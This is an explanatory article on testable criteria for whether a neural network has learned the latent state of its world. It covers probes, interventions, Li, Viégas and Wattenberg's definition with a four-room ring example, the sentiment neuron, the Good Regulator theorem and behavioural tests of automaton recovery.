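# When a neural network can be said to have learned the latent state of its world: testable criteria

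## What a latent state is, and what people mean by "world model"

In artificial intelligence, a world model is roughly a system's internal representation of its environment. Researchers use the phrase for very different things, from video generators to the cells in a rat's brain that respond to places. In one narrower sense, a neural network has a world model if it represents the hidden state of the process that generated its data. This narrower definition has the advantage that experiments can help determine whether a network meets it.

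The question arises because a network can predict well for different reasons. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025) describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions. In its training data, rulers appeared more often next to malignant lesions than benign ones, and the network learned to treat rulers as a sign of cancer. It scored well on photographs like those it was trained on.

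### A hidden state, and a network that sees only data

A data-generating process is whatever produces the data, such as two people playing a board game, customers writing reviews, or a camera in a living room. Its *latent state* consists of the facts about the process that determine what can happen next and that the network does not receive directly. The *state space* is the set of all latent states the process can be in. An *observation function* turns the state of the world into the data the network receives. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) points out that for images of handwritten digits, this function involves people, pens, paper and cameras, and nobody could write it down. But partial knowledge is enough, such as knowing that each person was trying to draw one of ten digits.

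We can make exact statements about a much smaller world. Four rooms, numbered 0 to 3, form a ring, and a walker starts in room 0. At each step, the process emits one symbol, or token. R moves the walker up one room and L moves it down one, counting modulo 4, so R leads from room 3 back to room 0. B rings a bell and leaves the walker in place. The bell is in room 0, so B can occur only there. All tokens allowed in the current room are equally likely.

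| Room | Allowed tokens and their probabilities | Where each token leads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | R 1/3, L 1/3, B 1/3 | R to 1, L to 3, B to 0 |
| 1 | R 1/2, L 1/2 | R to 2, L to 0 |
| 2 | R 1/2, L 1/2 | R to 3, L to 1 |
| 3 | R 1/2, L 1/2 | R to 0, L to 2 |

A network in this world learns to predict the next token in strings such as R L B R R, but it never receives a room number. The room is still the latent state because, given the room, the rest of the history doesn't help predict what comes next. The room is the number of Rs minus the number of Ls, modulo 4, so R R and L L both end in room 2, and the same futures follow with the same probabilities.

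In the table, rooms 1, 2 and 3 allow the same next tokens with the same probabilities, so a forecast of one token is not enough to tell them apart. Longer continuations differ, because L followed by B is possible only from room 1, and R followed by B only from room 3.

A network computes many intermediate numbers, called *activations*, between its input and its output. A *probe* is a simple function, often linear, that an experimenter fits to predict a fact about the world from the activations. For the four rooms, a linear probe computes four weighted sums of the activations, one per room, and predicts the room with the largest sum. The experimenter fits the weights on some histories and counts the correct predictions on others.

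A high score means that the room can be recovered from the activations, but it doesn't show that the rest of the network uses that information. The usual test for this is an *intervention*, in which the experimenter changes the activations while the network runs and checks whether the output changes as predicted. After the single token R, the walker is in room 1, so B should have probability zero. If the experimenter alters the activations until the probe's output is room 0, a network that relies on the encoded room should give B a probability of about one third.

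Li and colleagues illustrate both tools with a result from 2017. Alec Radford and others had trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and found one neuron whose activation tracked the sentiment of the text. The latent fact is the writer's attitude, and the probe consists of reading a single number. The network generated negative text when the researchers held that neuron at zero, and positive text when they held it at one.

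### Three kinds of process

The literature on latent states works mostly with three formal kinds of process.

A *finite automaton* has a finite set of states, a starting state, and a rule that gives the next state for each current state and each token allowed there. The tokens so far therefore determine the state.

A *hidden Markov model* moves between latent states at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and emits a visible symbol at each step. Someone who sees only the symbols usually cannot be certain of the state. The most they can have is a *belief state*, the probability distribution over latent states given everything observed so far.

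In a *decision process with actions and partial observation*, an agent chooses an action at each step. The action and the current state together determine the probabilities of the next state and of a reward. The agent's observations give only partial information about the state, so it has to use its past observations and actions to choose what to do next.

The four rooms, as described, behave like an automaton. If nobody knows the starting room, they become a hidden Markov model. After one R the walker could be in any room, and only the first B reveals which one. If a player chooses the moves and learns only whether the bell is in the current room, they become a simple decision process.

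### From small-scale models to simulators

The idea of a world model is older than the term "artificial intelligence". In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) called the power to predict events one of the most fundamental properties of thought, since it lets people design a bridge with a margin of safety instead of building it to see whether it collapses. He suggested that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head, try out alternatives on it, and act on the best. Neuroscientists later found that rats have place cells and grid cells, whose activity corresponds to the animal's location. This correspondence is close to what a probe learns, which is a function from neural activity to a fact about the world.

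Craik offered a hypothesis, whereas Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed a proof in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. In their set-up, a system is in some state S, a regulator takes an action R, and S and R together determine an outcome Z. For a thermostat, S is the outside temperature, R is the heating and Z is the indoor temperature. A regulator does well if Z has low entropy, meaning that the outcomes vary little.

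To prove this, suppose that a best possible regulator sometimes brings about one outcome and sometimes another in the same state. It could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always choosing whichever of the two is more common overall, so it was not the best possible. Every action that a best regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. The regulator can then keep just one of these actions for each state without changing the outcome, which makes its action a function of the state, R = h(S). Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

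The ring of rooms shows how little that requires. Suppose a regulator is told which room the walker is in and must bring it to room 0 in at most two steps. It steps down from room 1 and up from room 3, and from room 2 it can take two steps in either direction. A regulator that chooses the direction in room 2 by coin toss always succeeds, but its action is not a function of the room. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that such regulators exist but exclude them as "unnecessarily complex". The regulator that always goes down from room 2 does count as a model, even though it is just a four-line table and has to be told which room the walker is in.

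Later readers have criticized the theorem for this reason. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, observes that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the state, so a device that merely copies its input to its output would qualify. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that when one action is best in every state, a regulator that ignores the system also satisfies the theorem.

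The premises look even less plausible for trained networks. A network receives observations rather than the state, training seldom makes it optimal, and it is not guaranteed to be the simplest of the networks that perform equally well. Li and colleagues draw inspiration from the idea of a structural match between model and world, but consider the premises "highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings". Even where the premises hold, the conclusion concerns only how the network's output depends on the state, not what happens inside the network.

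Several people have tried to repair the result. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) proves a version for regulators with imperfect knowledge. Wentworth goes further and asks when a regulator must build a model. In his version, information arrives in two rounds. The regulator must carry a summary of the first round into the second and keep it as small as possible, and the second round can set any of many tasks. The smallest summary that still allows the best decision in every task is then equivalent to the probability distribution over the system's state given the first round, which is called a belief state. This is closer to a network with memory, but it still assumes optimal decisions and minimal storage.

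In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) drop those demands. They prove that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment that it updates as sensory input comes in. But the observer supplies part of the interpretation, and the model may be trivial, so the theorem also covers the many artificial creatures that do their task with no apparent model. None of these theorems therefore removes the need to examine the particular network.

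Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, gave the phrase a more practical meaning. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built an agent with three parts for a car-racing game. The first part compresses each video frame into 32 numbers. The second, a network with a memory, predicts the next 32 numbers from the current ones and the agent's action. The third, a linear controller with only 867 parameters, steers the car. The first two parts were trained on 10,000 runs of random driving, without access to the rewards. When the controller received only the compressed frames, it averaged 632 ± 251 over 100 trials. When it also received the predictor's memory, it averaged 906 ± 21, above the 900 needed to solve the game. In a second game, where the agent dodges fireballs, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the predictor's simulation and then moved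 it to the real game.

Here the designers built a module and called it a world model, so nobody has to discover whether one exists. A good driving score does not show whether the module's memory encodes the car's position and speed. The same applies to recent video generators, whose developers often present frame prediction as a way of modelling the world.

Many people use the term more loosely. Li and colleagues quote two phrases from a 2022 paper by Yann LeCun, "common sense" and "internal models of how the world works", as examples of vagueness. Mitchell collects three differing definitions from the literature. The first requires only internal representations that simulate aspects of the external world. The second requires that these representations preserve the causal structure needed for the agent's tasks, and the third that they also be efficient to use.

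She finds a scale by Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, more helpful. It ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer. At the bottom is a look-up table of stored answers. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show where the planets will be tomorrow. A gravitational simulator can show what would happen if the Sun were heavier. A network that encodes the walker's room has something like the map. If it also updates the room correctly with each token, it is closer to the orrery.

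In research on sequence models, "world model" and "latent state" come closest to meaning the same thing. In 2022, Kenneth Li and five others trained a network on lists of moves from the game Othello and found a fairly concise function that maps its activations to the board position. Other researchers have looked in networks' activations for chess positions, the situation described in a short English text, and geography.

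### One set of findings, two verdicts

There is also a disagreement about Othello that seems to have little to do with the facts. Taking later investigations of the Othello network into account, Li and colleagues hold that it has an internal world model and also predicts using "a variety of brittle heuristics". *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, in Quanta Magazine, says that systems of this kind appear to learn "bags of heuristics" instead of world models, and gives a coherent Othello board as an example of what researchers look for but find only in pieces. Neither account includes a measurement that supporters of the other would have to reject.

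In the four-room example, suppose that a linear probe recovers the room on 97 of 100 new histories and that interventions usually shift the probability of B as they should, but that the network predicts the bell in the wrong room after a very long run of Rs. Two researchers could accept all three results and still disagree about whether the network has a world model. One uses the term for an encoding of the state that influences the output, and says the network has one. The other uses it for a single consistent account of the rooms that holds for every history, and says it does not. More experiments on this network will not settle the disagreement, because it is about what "world model" means.

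Researchers who work on world models don't agree on what the term means. In April 2025 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) held its first workshop on the subject, where a panel that included Ha, Schmidhuber, Chelsea Finn and Jeff Clune were asked what they meant by a world model. According to *What is the "Correct" Definition of World Modeling?* (2026), an essay by a researcher who was there, their answers differed substantially, and the field still has no generally accepted, rigorous definition. Zidan, Pan and colleagues survey the whole area in *World Models* (2026) and find two senses of the term. In reinforcement learning it has a narrow sense, a learned rule for the next state together with a predictor of reward. Elsewhere it has a broad sense, a general-purpose simulator that supports causal and counterfactual reasoning. They also find that the communities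 involved often work in relative isolation.

### What a criterion has to do

Some of this ambiguity is harmless, but it causes problems when results have to be compared. A probe score from Othello and one from the rooms are comparable only if both teams state which facts they count as the latent state, which functions they allow as probes, and which control they used (an untrained network, for instance, shows what score the test gives when nothing was learned). Shared terms also make claims testable. No result could refute "the network understands the rooms", but an experiment could refute "a linear probe recovers the room from this layer, and not from the same layer before training".

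Each finding needs its own name. A state is *readable* if a function can recover it from the activations, *learned* if an equally simple function cannot recover it from the raw input, and *causal* if it affects the output. The two researchers above could then agree that the network has a causal model of the rooms that is *local*, meaning valid only for shorter histories, and ask why it fails on longer ones.

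Li and colleagues want a definition of "world model" that fits the spirit of existing usage, can be tested by experiment and is not vacuous. To fit existing usage, the definition can't be too strict. If only a full causal simulator counted, it would exclude the sentiment neuron and the Othello board, which are the kind of cases people mean when they say a network has a world model. Their definition therefore rests on a simple map from activations to a simplified state of the world, and does not require the network to represent the effects of actions, though others do. To be testable, the definition must also allow some error, because hardly any network performs its task perfectly. If the encoded state had to match the true state exactly, nearly every network would fail, so experimenters have to decide how close is close enough.

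The third requirement is the awkward one. If a network's activations merely copy the tokens it has received, a probe that can compute any function will still recover the room every time. It can subtract the number of Ls from the number of Rs and take the remainder modulo 4, but then all the arithmetic happens in the probe. If an experimenter trains a network to output the room number, the network does encode the room, but largely because the task requires it.

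Li and colleagues also describe a program that predicts every position in tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves in a stored table. They see no use in saying that it has a model of the game, given how it works, even though someone who judged it only by its answers would find nothing wrong with it.

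## The internal view: the state can be read from the network by a simple map

Li and colleagues take the central idea of their definition, a simple map from activations to the state of the world, from probing. They mainly add conditions that separate the interesting cases from those where the data or the task makes it almost inevitable that the state can be read this way.

### Two routes from the world to the model

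In this definition, the world W can be anything that a function can take as its argument. The observation function α turns the world into data in an input space X, and the network computes a function f from X to an output space Y. We can look inside the network by cutting it in two. The first part, f₁, turns the input into the activations at the cut, which lie in a space Z. The second part, f₂, turns those activations into the output, so f = f₂ ∘ f₁.

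A world model consists of a space M and two functions that lead to it. The modelling function φ₁ goes from W to M and keeps only the facts about the world that the model covers. The readout g goes from Z to M, and it is what an experimenter fits as a probe. Z contains the world model M if

φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

```
X --f₁--> Z --f₂--> Y
^         |
α         g
|         v
W --φ₁--> M
```

The equation means that the two routes from W to M always end at the same point. Mathematicians call such a diagram commutative. Li and colleagues illustrate it with a robot vacuum cleaner, where W is a real living room, α is the robot's camera, and M is a floor plan with the robot's position marked on it. A person in the room could mark that position directly. If g recovers the same position from the network that drives the motors, the network contains a world model.

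The same symbols cover the four rooms and the sentiment neuron.

| Symbol | Role | Four rooms | Sentiment neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | world | the walker, the ring and the path so far | people writing reviews, with their feelings |
| α | observation function | writes down one token per step | the writing and collecting of reviews |
| X | input | the tokens so far | the text so far |
| Z | activations at the cut | one layer of the network | the network's 4,096 units |
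| Y | output | probabilities of R, L and B | probabilities of the next character |
| M | world model | a point for the current room | the writer's sentiment |
| φ₁ | modelling function | looks up which room the walker is in | a human labeller's judgement |
| g | readout | two weighted sums of activations | the value of one neuron |

For the rooms, we also have to choose how to write the tokens and the rooms as numbers. At each step, the input has three entries, one for each possible token, with a 1 for the token that occurred and 0 for the others. For M, we place room p on a circle at (cos(πp/2), sin(πp/2)), so rooms 0, 1, 2 and 3 lie at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). If two weighted sums of the activations, each plus a constant, give the correct point after every history, Z contains a world model of the room.

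This choice of M matters. If the activations consist only of the circle, no weighted sum of them gives the room as a single number from 0 to 3. Rooms 0 and 2 lie opposite each other, as do rooms 1 and 3, so any weighted sum has the same average over both pairs. But the room numbers average 1 for the first pair and 2 for the second.

### Why both functions have to be simple

As it stands, the equation is too easy to satisfy. For any readout g, such as the value of the seventeenth neuron in an untrained network, we can define φ₁ as g ∘ f₁ ∘ α, and the diagram commutes by definition. But φ₁ is then the number this neuron produces after a given walk, which nobody could work out without running the network.

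Li and colleagues therefore require that both functions come from classes of simple functions that the experimenter fixes in advance. They write F_W for the class that φ₁ must belong to and F_Z for the class of g. F_Z is usually the class of linear functions. A narrower class allows only the value of a single neuron, and a wider one allows two-layer networks with a limited number of neurons. The limit on g is needed because an unrestricted g can compute the room even from a network that merely copies its tokens.

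Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that interventions may not expose a readout that computes the state itself instead of reading it from the network. They study causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network carries out a given algorithm. An experimenter fits a map from activations to the algorithm's variables, uses the map to alter one of these variables inside the network, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm's output would. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any invertible function, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. In their experiments, with sufficiently powerful maps, untrained language models with random weights passed 100% of the intervention tests on a task of choosing the right name in a sentence about two people.

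They also found that the map needed for a perfect score became simpler as training progressed. So a match can still be informative if the experimenter reports how complex the map was.

Linear maps reduce this problem but don't remove it. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives theoretical conditions and experiments in which linear maps combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable the experimenter was looking for. The risk grew with a more flexible map. In one test, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. But a class of maps that is too narrow will miss a state that the network encodes in a more complicated way. The definition leaves the choice of class to the experimenter and requires only that it be made before the result is known.

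### Learned: not already in the input

Even with a simple readout, the credit may belong to the data. Let F_X be a class of functions from X to M that matches F_Z, so that if F_Z contains the linear functions of the activations, F_X contains the linear functions of the input. A world model is *learned* if no function k in F_X satisfies

k = g ∘ f₁

If the rooms lay on an endless line instead of a ring, the walker's position would be the number of Rs minus the number of Ls. This is a weighted sum of the input entries, with weight 1 for every R, −1 for every L and 0 for every B. A linear probe on a trained network would find the position, but so would a linear probe on the raw tokens, so the network may have a world model of the position, but not a learned one.

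On the ring, two moves are enough to change the conclusion. Two moves in the same direction put the walker in room 2, where the cosine is −1, and two moves in opposite directions return it to room 0, where the cosine is 1. If s₁ and s₂ are the moves, each 1 for R or −1 for L, then the cosine is −s₁s₂, which depends on the product of the two inputs.

No linear map gives this product. A linear map adds up a fixed contribution from each token in each place. The histories R R and L L together contain R and L once in each place, and so do R L and L R, so the map's values must have the same total for both pairs. But the cosines total −2 for the first pair and 2 for the second. This also rules out a linear classifier with one score per room, since it would have to score room 2 above room 0 for both histories in the first pair and room 0 above room 2 for both in the second. A linear map can count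 moves but can't reduce the count modulo 4, so the network has to compute that reduction.

Comparing the two classes can be harder when Z has many more dimensions than X, because a linear map on Z then has many more weights to adjust. Li and colleagues suggest a comparison with a random network in such cases. They also warn that data can already contain a surprisingly sophisticated model, as word co-occurrence counts and long records of a single measurement of a physical system do.

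### Emergent: not already in the output

A state can also be readable simply because the task calls for it. To exclude this, Li and colleagues call a world model *emergent* if no function k from Y to M, in a class F_Y that again matches F_Z, satisfies

k ∘ f₂ = g

Here "emergent" has nothing to do with abilities that appear suddenly during training, which is another common use of the word.

Rooms 1, 2 and 3 share the same next-token probabilities, so no function of a perfect network's output can distinguish them. The room is therefore emergent. A smaller model of the same world, in which M records only whether the walker is in room 0, fails the condition because M can be computed as three times the probability of B, which is a linear function of the output.

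This example also shows why an emergent state is more informative. Predicting the next token requires only knowing whether the walker is in room 0. A network that processes tokens one at a time, without access to earlier ones, must still keep rooms 1, 2 and 3 distinct because later predictions depend on the difference. A transformer has access to all earlier tokens at every step, so it could recompute whether the walker is in room 0 each time and never represent which room the walker is in. If a probe finds the room in a transformer, it has found more than the next prediction requires.

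### Causal: the output depends on it

Nothing so far connects M to f₂. Suppose a network for the four rooms has two groups of neurons at the cut. The first group encodes the room as a point on the circle. The second encodes only whether the walker is in room 0, and f₂ takes input only from the second group. The room is readable, learned and emergent in this network, but the neurons that encode it as a point on the circle have no effect on the output.

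A world model is *causally complete* if there is a function φ₂ from M to Y such that

φ₂ ∘ g = f₂

The value of the model then determines the entire output. For the rooms, φ₂ maps the point (1, 0) to a probability of 1/3 for each token, and each of the other three points to probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 0. When the equation holds, we can describe the network's output as a function of the room, and we can predict the effect of a change in the activations from how it changes the encoded room.

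On ordinary histories, the network with two groups of neurons also satisfies this equation, because its two groups always agree. The difference appears only with activations that no history produces, so Li and colleagues recommend testing causality there too. After R R, the walker is in room 2 and the readout is (−1, 0). The experimenter moves the readout to (1, 0), the point for room 0, by adding a vector to the activations. If the network uses the encoded room, the probability of B rises from 0 to 1/3, while R and L each fall from 1/2 to 1/3. If the experimenter changes only the first group in the two-group network, the output does not change.

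Many different edit vectors move the readout by the same amount but differ in what else they change, so one that also disturbed the second group could produce a misleading success. Changing room 2 into room 1 would test nothing, because both rooms have the same next-token probabilities.

Complete models are probably rare. Li and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will find one in ChatGPT, and expect them only in artificial tasks such as modular addition. Their weaker condition concerns a single aspect of the output, A, which a function h extracts from Y. A world model is *causal* if

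φ₂ ∘ g = h ∘ f₂

where φ₂ now leads from M to A.

```
X --f₁--> Z --f₂--> Y
^         |         |
α         g         h
|         v         v
W --φ₁--> M --φ₂--> A
```

If a walker tends to keep going in the direction of its last move, the room still determines the probability of the bell but no longer determines the split between R and L. A model of the room is then not causally complete, though it can still be causal if h picks out the probability of B.

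The aspect must also vary. For the original walker, let h be the probability of R minus the probability of L. A perfect network makes h zero in every room, so a φ₂ that always returns zero satisfies the equation for any M, however irrelevant. To exclude such cases, Li and colleagues require that h ∘ f₂ ∘ f₁ not be constant.

### Local: valid for part of the world

These equations are supposed to hold for every state of the world. A *local* world model satisfies them only for a subset W′ of W. The motivating case is a language model that Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas studied in 2021. They tuned it on short English descriptions of actions in a small domain and found evidence that it encoded the resulting situation, but there was no evidence that this encoding explained the model's behaviour on unrelated text. Li and colleagues speculate that such contextual models are the most we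 can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

For the rooms, W′ could contain only walks of up to 20 steps. Shrinking it further can make the other conditions fail. On one-step walks, R leads to room 1, L to room 3 and B to room 0, so three fixed contributions, one for each token, give the right point. The room is then a linear function of the input, and the model no longer counts as learned. The fewer situations a model has to cover, the easier it is for an equally simple function of the raw data to match it. A claim about a local model therefore has to specify W′, and the comparison with the input has to use the same W′.

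### Where to cut a transformer

The definition requires that f₂ receive everything it uses through Z. This is easy to satisfy in a recurrent network like the one with the sentiment neuron, because a single set of stored values carries all the information from one token to the next.

A transformer computes activations for every token at every layer, and later layers can use the activations of earlier tokens. Z must therefore include the activations for all the tokens at the chosen layer. The final token's activations are enough only at the last layer. Transformers also add each layer's input to its output through a residual connection. The cut has to come after this addition, because otherwise information would bypass the cut.

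Experimenters often probe only the last token. This fits the definition, since g need not depend on the rest of Z. The definition also allows editing only the last token, but the result is harder to interpret. If an experimenter overwrites the encoded room at the last token of one layer, the next layer can still attend to the unedited tokens and reconstruct the original room, so the edit may fail even though the network normally uses that encoding.

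In the Othello network, editing the last token's activations at several layers in succession had stronger effects. This seems to conflict with a definition based on a single cut, but Li and colleagues reply that it amounts to a series of interventions at different cuts. They compare a transformer's shared activations to scratch paper, where many layers write and read parts of a model. It can be possible to read the model from one layer even when changing it effectively requires edits at several.

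### The sentiment neuron

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) describes the sentiment neuron, one of 4,096 units in a recurrent network trained on 82 million reviews. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the researchers found it while fitting a linear sentiment classifier to these units, with a penalty that discourages large numbers of nonzero weights. The classifier used surprisingly few units, and one of them was highly predictive by itself. On IMDB film reviews, a threshold on that unit gave the right label 92.30% of the time, compared with 92.88% for a classifier with all 4,096 units.

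So g is about as simple as a readout can be, and the fit is good. The neuron also counts as learned, though the test is lenient. If the readouts on Z are single neurons, the matching functions on X use single characters, and no single character shows whether a reviewer is pleased. A harder comparison is with an older classifier that Radford and colleagues cite, which learns from labelled reviews and uses phrases of up to three words. It reached 91.87% on the same reviews. This suggests that much of the sentiment can be read from short phrases, but it doesn't change the conclusion, because phrases are not a linear function of characters.

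The model is plausibly emergent as well, because one can infer little about the reviewer's mood from the probability of one particular next character. It is not causally complete, since the mood doesn't determine the next letter.

For the weaker causal condition, A is the sentiment of the text that the network generates and h is a human reader's judgement of it. Li and colleagues give the two intervention values as zero and one, but Radford and colleagues held the neuron at −1 or 1 throughout generation. The resulting negative reviews sometimes contained positive sentences, perhaps because the corpus had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star. Radford and colleagues report random samples rather than a success rate, so their evidence shows that the neuron influences sentiment but not how closely the equation holds. The model is also local. OpenAI notes that the network performs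 worse the further a text departs from reviews.

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) questioned whether the sentiment neuron is special. They repeated the classification on four sets of reviews, with and without the neuron. On short film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a classifier using all the neurons scored 91.76%, one using all but the sentiment neuron scored 91.87%, and one using only the sentiment neuron scored 88.52%. They also trained 1,000 classifiers on random sets of 100 neurons each, and most of these scored higher than the classifier using only the sentiment neuron.

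These results count against the original suggestion that a single number holds almost everything the network retains about sentiment. They count less against the claim that the network has a world model, because the definition requires only that at least one simple readout exist. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron from the classifier's features but left it in the running network, so they did not test its effect on generated text.

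Another of their findings is more troubling for the definition. When they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of each test review from the Treebank, the accuracy of the classifier that uses all the units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. This suggests that the network's final activations reflect the most recent words more than the review as a whole. The experiment didn't test the sentiment neuron directly, but Radford and colleagues describe that neuron as a running estimate of *local* sentiment. If so, M may be the tone of the last passage rather than the writer's state of mind. The neuron would still contain a model, but with a different φ₁.

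Later work found similar structure in transformers. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) looked for a direction in the activations, which is a weighted sum of many neurons, instead of a single neuron. The researchers paired positive and negative film reviews and swapped the activations along this direction at one layer. With their best direction, the output switched between "Positive" and "Negative" in 53.5% of cases, compared with 0.6% for a random direction. Removing the sentiment direction reduced the model's accuracy above chance by 76%, and removing it only at the commas caused nearly half of that loss. The model had gathered information about sentiment at punctuation marks, which illustrates why a cut through a transformer has to include every token.

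This is stronger causal evidence than the 2017 samples because it includes a rate and a control. But the output on these prompts is a sentiment label, so a linear function of the output would recover the sentiment. The direction is therefore causal on these prompts but not emergent.

### How simple, and how close?

The definition leaves two matters to judgement. One is which functions to include in F_W, the class from which φ₁ must come. If the world is a mathematical object, we can use a standard class of simple functions. For a world that includes reviewers and their moods, Li and colleagues propose "human-interpretable" functions, meaning ones that a person can describe and understand. They admit that this class is somewhat vague, and that even familiar descriptions such as "is grammatical" are hard to formalise. Their practical solution is to let human labellers compute φ₁.

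Labellers make the function measurable, but they don't settle which function the network's activations match. "The writer's overall attitude" and "the tone of the last sentence" are both easy to understand, and they agree on most reviews. To choose between them, an experimenter needs reviews on which they differ, which Donnelly and Roegiest made by adding a word at the end. There is also no clear point at which a description becomes too complicated. "The current room" is surely interpretable. "The current room, or the next one up if the bell has rung an odd number of times" is still understandable, but it sounds more like a description of the probe's errors than of the world.

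Li and colleagues treat all their equations as approximations, and how close the fit must be depends on the context. They consider it reasonable to accept a readout that does significantly better than chance as evidence that the network has done more than memorise superficial statistics. A network may combine a world model with unrelated heuristics, and an imperfect fit is then a sign that the world model explains only part of the network's behaviour.

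In the four rooms, "better than chance" would be a weak standard. After a long walk, the walker is in room 0 a third of the time and in each of the other rooms two ninths of the time, because the bell sometimes keeps it in room 0. Always guessing room 0 is therefore right in three cases out of nine. If the activations reveal only whether the room number is odd or even, a probe that guesses room 0 for even and room 1 for odd is right in five cases out of nine. That is far above chance, even though the activations do not distinguish room 1 from room 3. Detecting this requires a list of which rooms the probe confuses with which, in addition to the overall score.

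Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, argue that networks can differ greatly even when a linear probe fits each of them perfectly. They propose a stricter notion, the *linear world model*, in which the activations must also be close to a linear function of the latent state. In a simulation, they trained networks to recover two hidden coordinates, with and without a penalty on large weights. A linear probe recovered the coordinates perfectly from both kinds of network, but the coordinates accounted for 99% of the variance in the activations with the penalty and 78% without it. They also tested six pretrained vision networks and found more structure than random weights would produce, but far less than a linear world model requires.

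The stricter notion suits a network that represents one small world. It may be too demanding for a language model, whose activations must also carry grammar, topic and much else. Sentiment, for example, would account for little of the variance in the activations, however accurately the network encoded it. The reverse test measures how much of the representation a given state takes up, and Li and colleagues' definition deliberately doesn't depend on that.

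### States without actions

Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions out of the definition because they want a minimal set of criteria. They think representing the current state in a nontrivial way is already interesting. Their precedents are the place cells of rats and the map-like representations found in artificial agents trained to navigate. They would welcome testable criteria for internal simulation, but regard a joint model of states, actions and results as a later extension.

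The drawback is that a network can satisfy every condition above without containing a rule for how the state changes. Suppose one network for the four rooms stores the current room number and adds one to it when it receives an R, while another recounts all the Rs and Ls from the start at every step. Both can satisfy the conditions, but only the first contains anything like the rule that R leads from room 1 to room 2.

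### Why look inside at all?

Li and colleagues reject judging a network only by whether its predictions are right, without examining its activations, because programs like their tic-tac-toe table would also pass. They point out that people who argue about world models usually want to know how a system works and whether its success will carry over to situations outside the test. A table for the four rooms with all 6,503 possible histories of ten tokens would predict the eleventh token perfectly but would have no entries for predicting the twelfth.

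Whether their definition excludes such a table depends on the readout. Suppose the table is a network with one neuron per history, which switches on only when that history occurs. A linear readout has two weights for each neuron, so its 13,006 weights can store the right point on the circle for every history. The diagram commutes, and the room is still neither a linear function of the input nor any function of the output. Switching off one neuron and switching on another also changes the output as expected from the change in room. Under a literal reading of the definition, this table therefore has a causally complete world model with linear readouts.

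Experimenters can detect a lookup table by the ordinary practice of fitting the probe on some histories and testing it on others. The probe fails on the new histories because their neurons were never active during the fitting. It would also do just as well if histories were assigned to neurons at random. Li and colleagues acknowledge that linear functions become powerful in high dimensions, and the lookup table is an extreme example. To rule out a lookup table, either F_Z has to be small compared with the number of histories, or the readout has to succeed on histories that weren't used to choose it.

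A network can also have a good internal map but behave poorly. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined a transformer trained on random walks through Manhattan. Earlier researchers had reconstructed a street map from the routes it generated, and the result looked nothing like the real city. Beckmann and colleagues found that its activations nevertheless encode the intersections, with a linear readout that was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of them. Overwriting the encoded position with an intersection next to the destination could make the network's next move lead there. This worked at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test.

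The same network separately encodes the direction of its destination. When Beckmann and colleagues removed that encoding, the network's moves remained legal, but it had great difficulty reaching distant destinations. In Li and colleagues' terms, the encoded intersection is a causal model of which moves are legal, but it is not causally complete. Beckmann and colleagues trace the impossible routes to moments when the encoded position becomes weak and noisy, so that the network briefly acts as if it were at another intersection. They conclude that researchers should study the several mechanisms a network uses to model its world, instead of looking for one self-contained model at one layer.

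## The behavioural view: histories that end in the same state must be treated alike

In the Manhattan network, a linear readout found the current intersection in the activations nearly every time, yet the network sometimes gave impossible directions. Anyone who mainly wants correct directions could test the output instead of the activations. Two histories that end in the same state have the same possible futures, so a network that predicts from the state should treat them alike. If they end in different states, their possible futures differ at some point, and the network's behaviour should differ too.

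Keyon Vafa of Harvard University and his co-authors have proposed two tests based on this idea. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) compares the continuations that a network accepts after different histories. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang et al., 2025) trains a network further on many small tasks and compares how it generalises.

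Neither test requires access to the network's internals, so both work for any architecture. The 2025 paper gives further reasons for preferring behaviour. The internals of large networks are hard to understand, and even a correct account of them may not predict what the network does with new data. Several different states may be readable from the same activations, and probing doesn't show which of them the network uses. A probe's score also depends on how the experimenter writes the state down, as with the circle and the room numbers. For a behavioural test, the experimenter needs to know only whether two histories end in the same room.

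### Recovering an automaton

The 2024 test assumes that the world is a finite automaton, as the four rooms are. Let A(q) be the set of continuations that the automaton allows from state q. A network gives every possible next token a probability, so there is also a set N(s) of continuations that it could generate after a history s, namely those in which each token has a probability above zero. The network *recovers* the automaton if

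N(s) = A(q) for every state q and every history s that leads to q.

Only the sets matter, so a network that gave the bell a probability of 0.2 in room 0, instead of 1/3, could still recover the four rooms.

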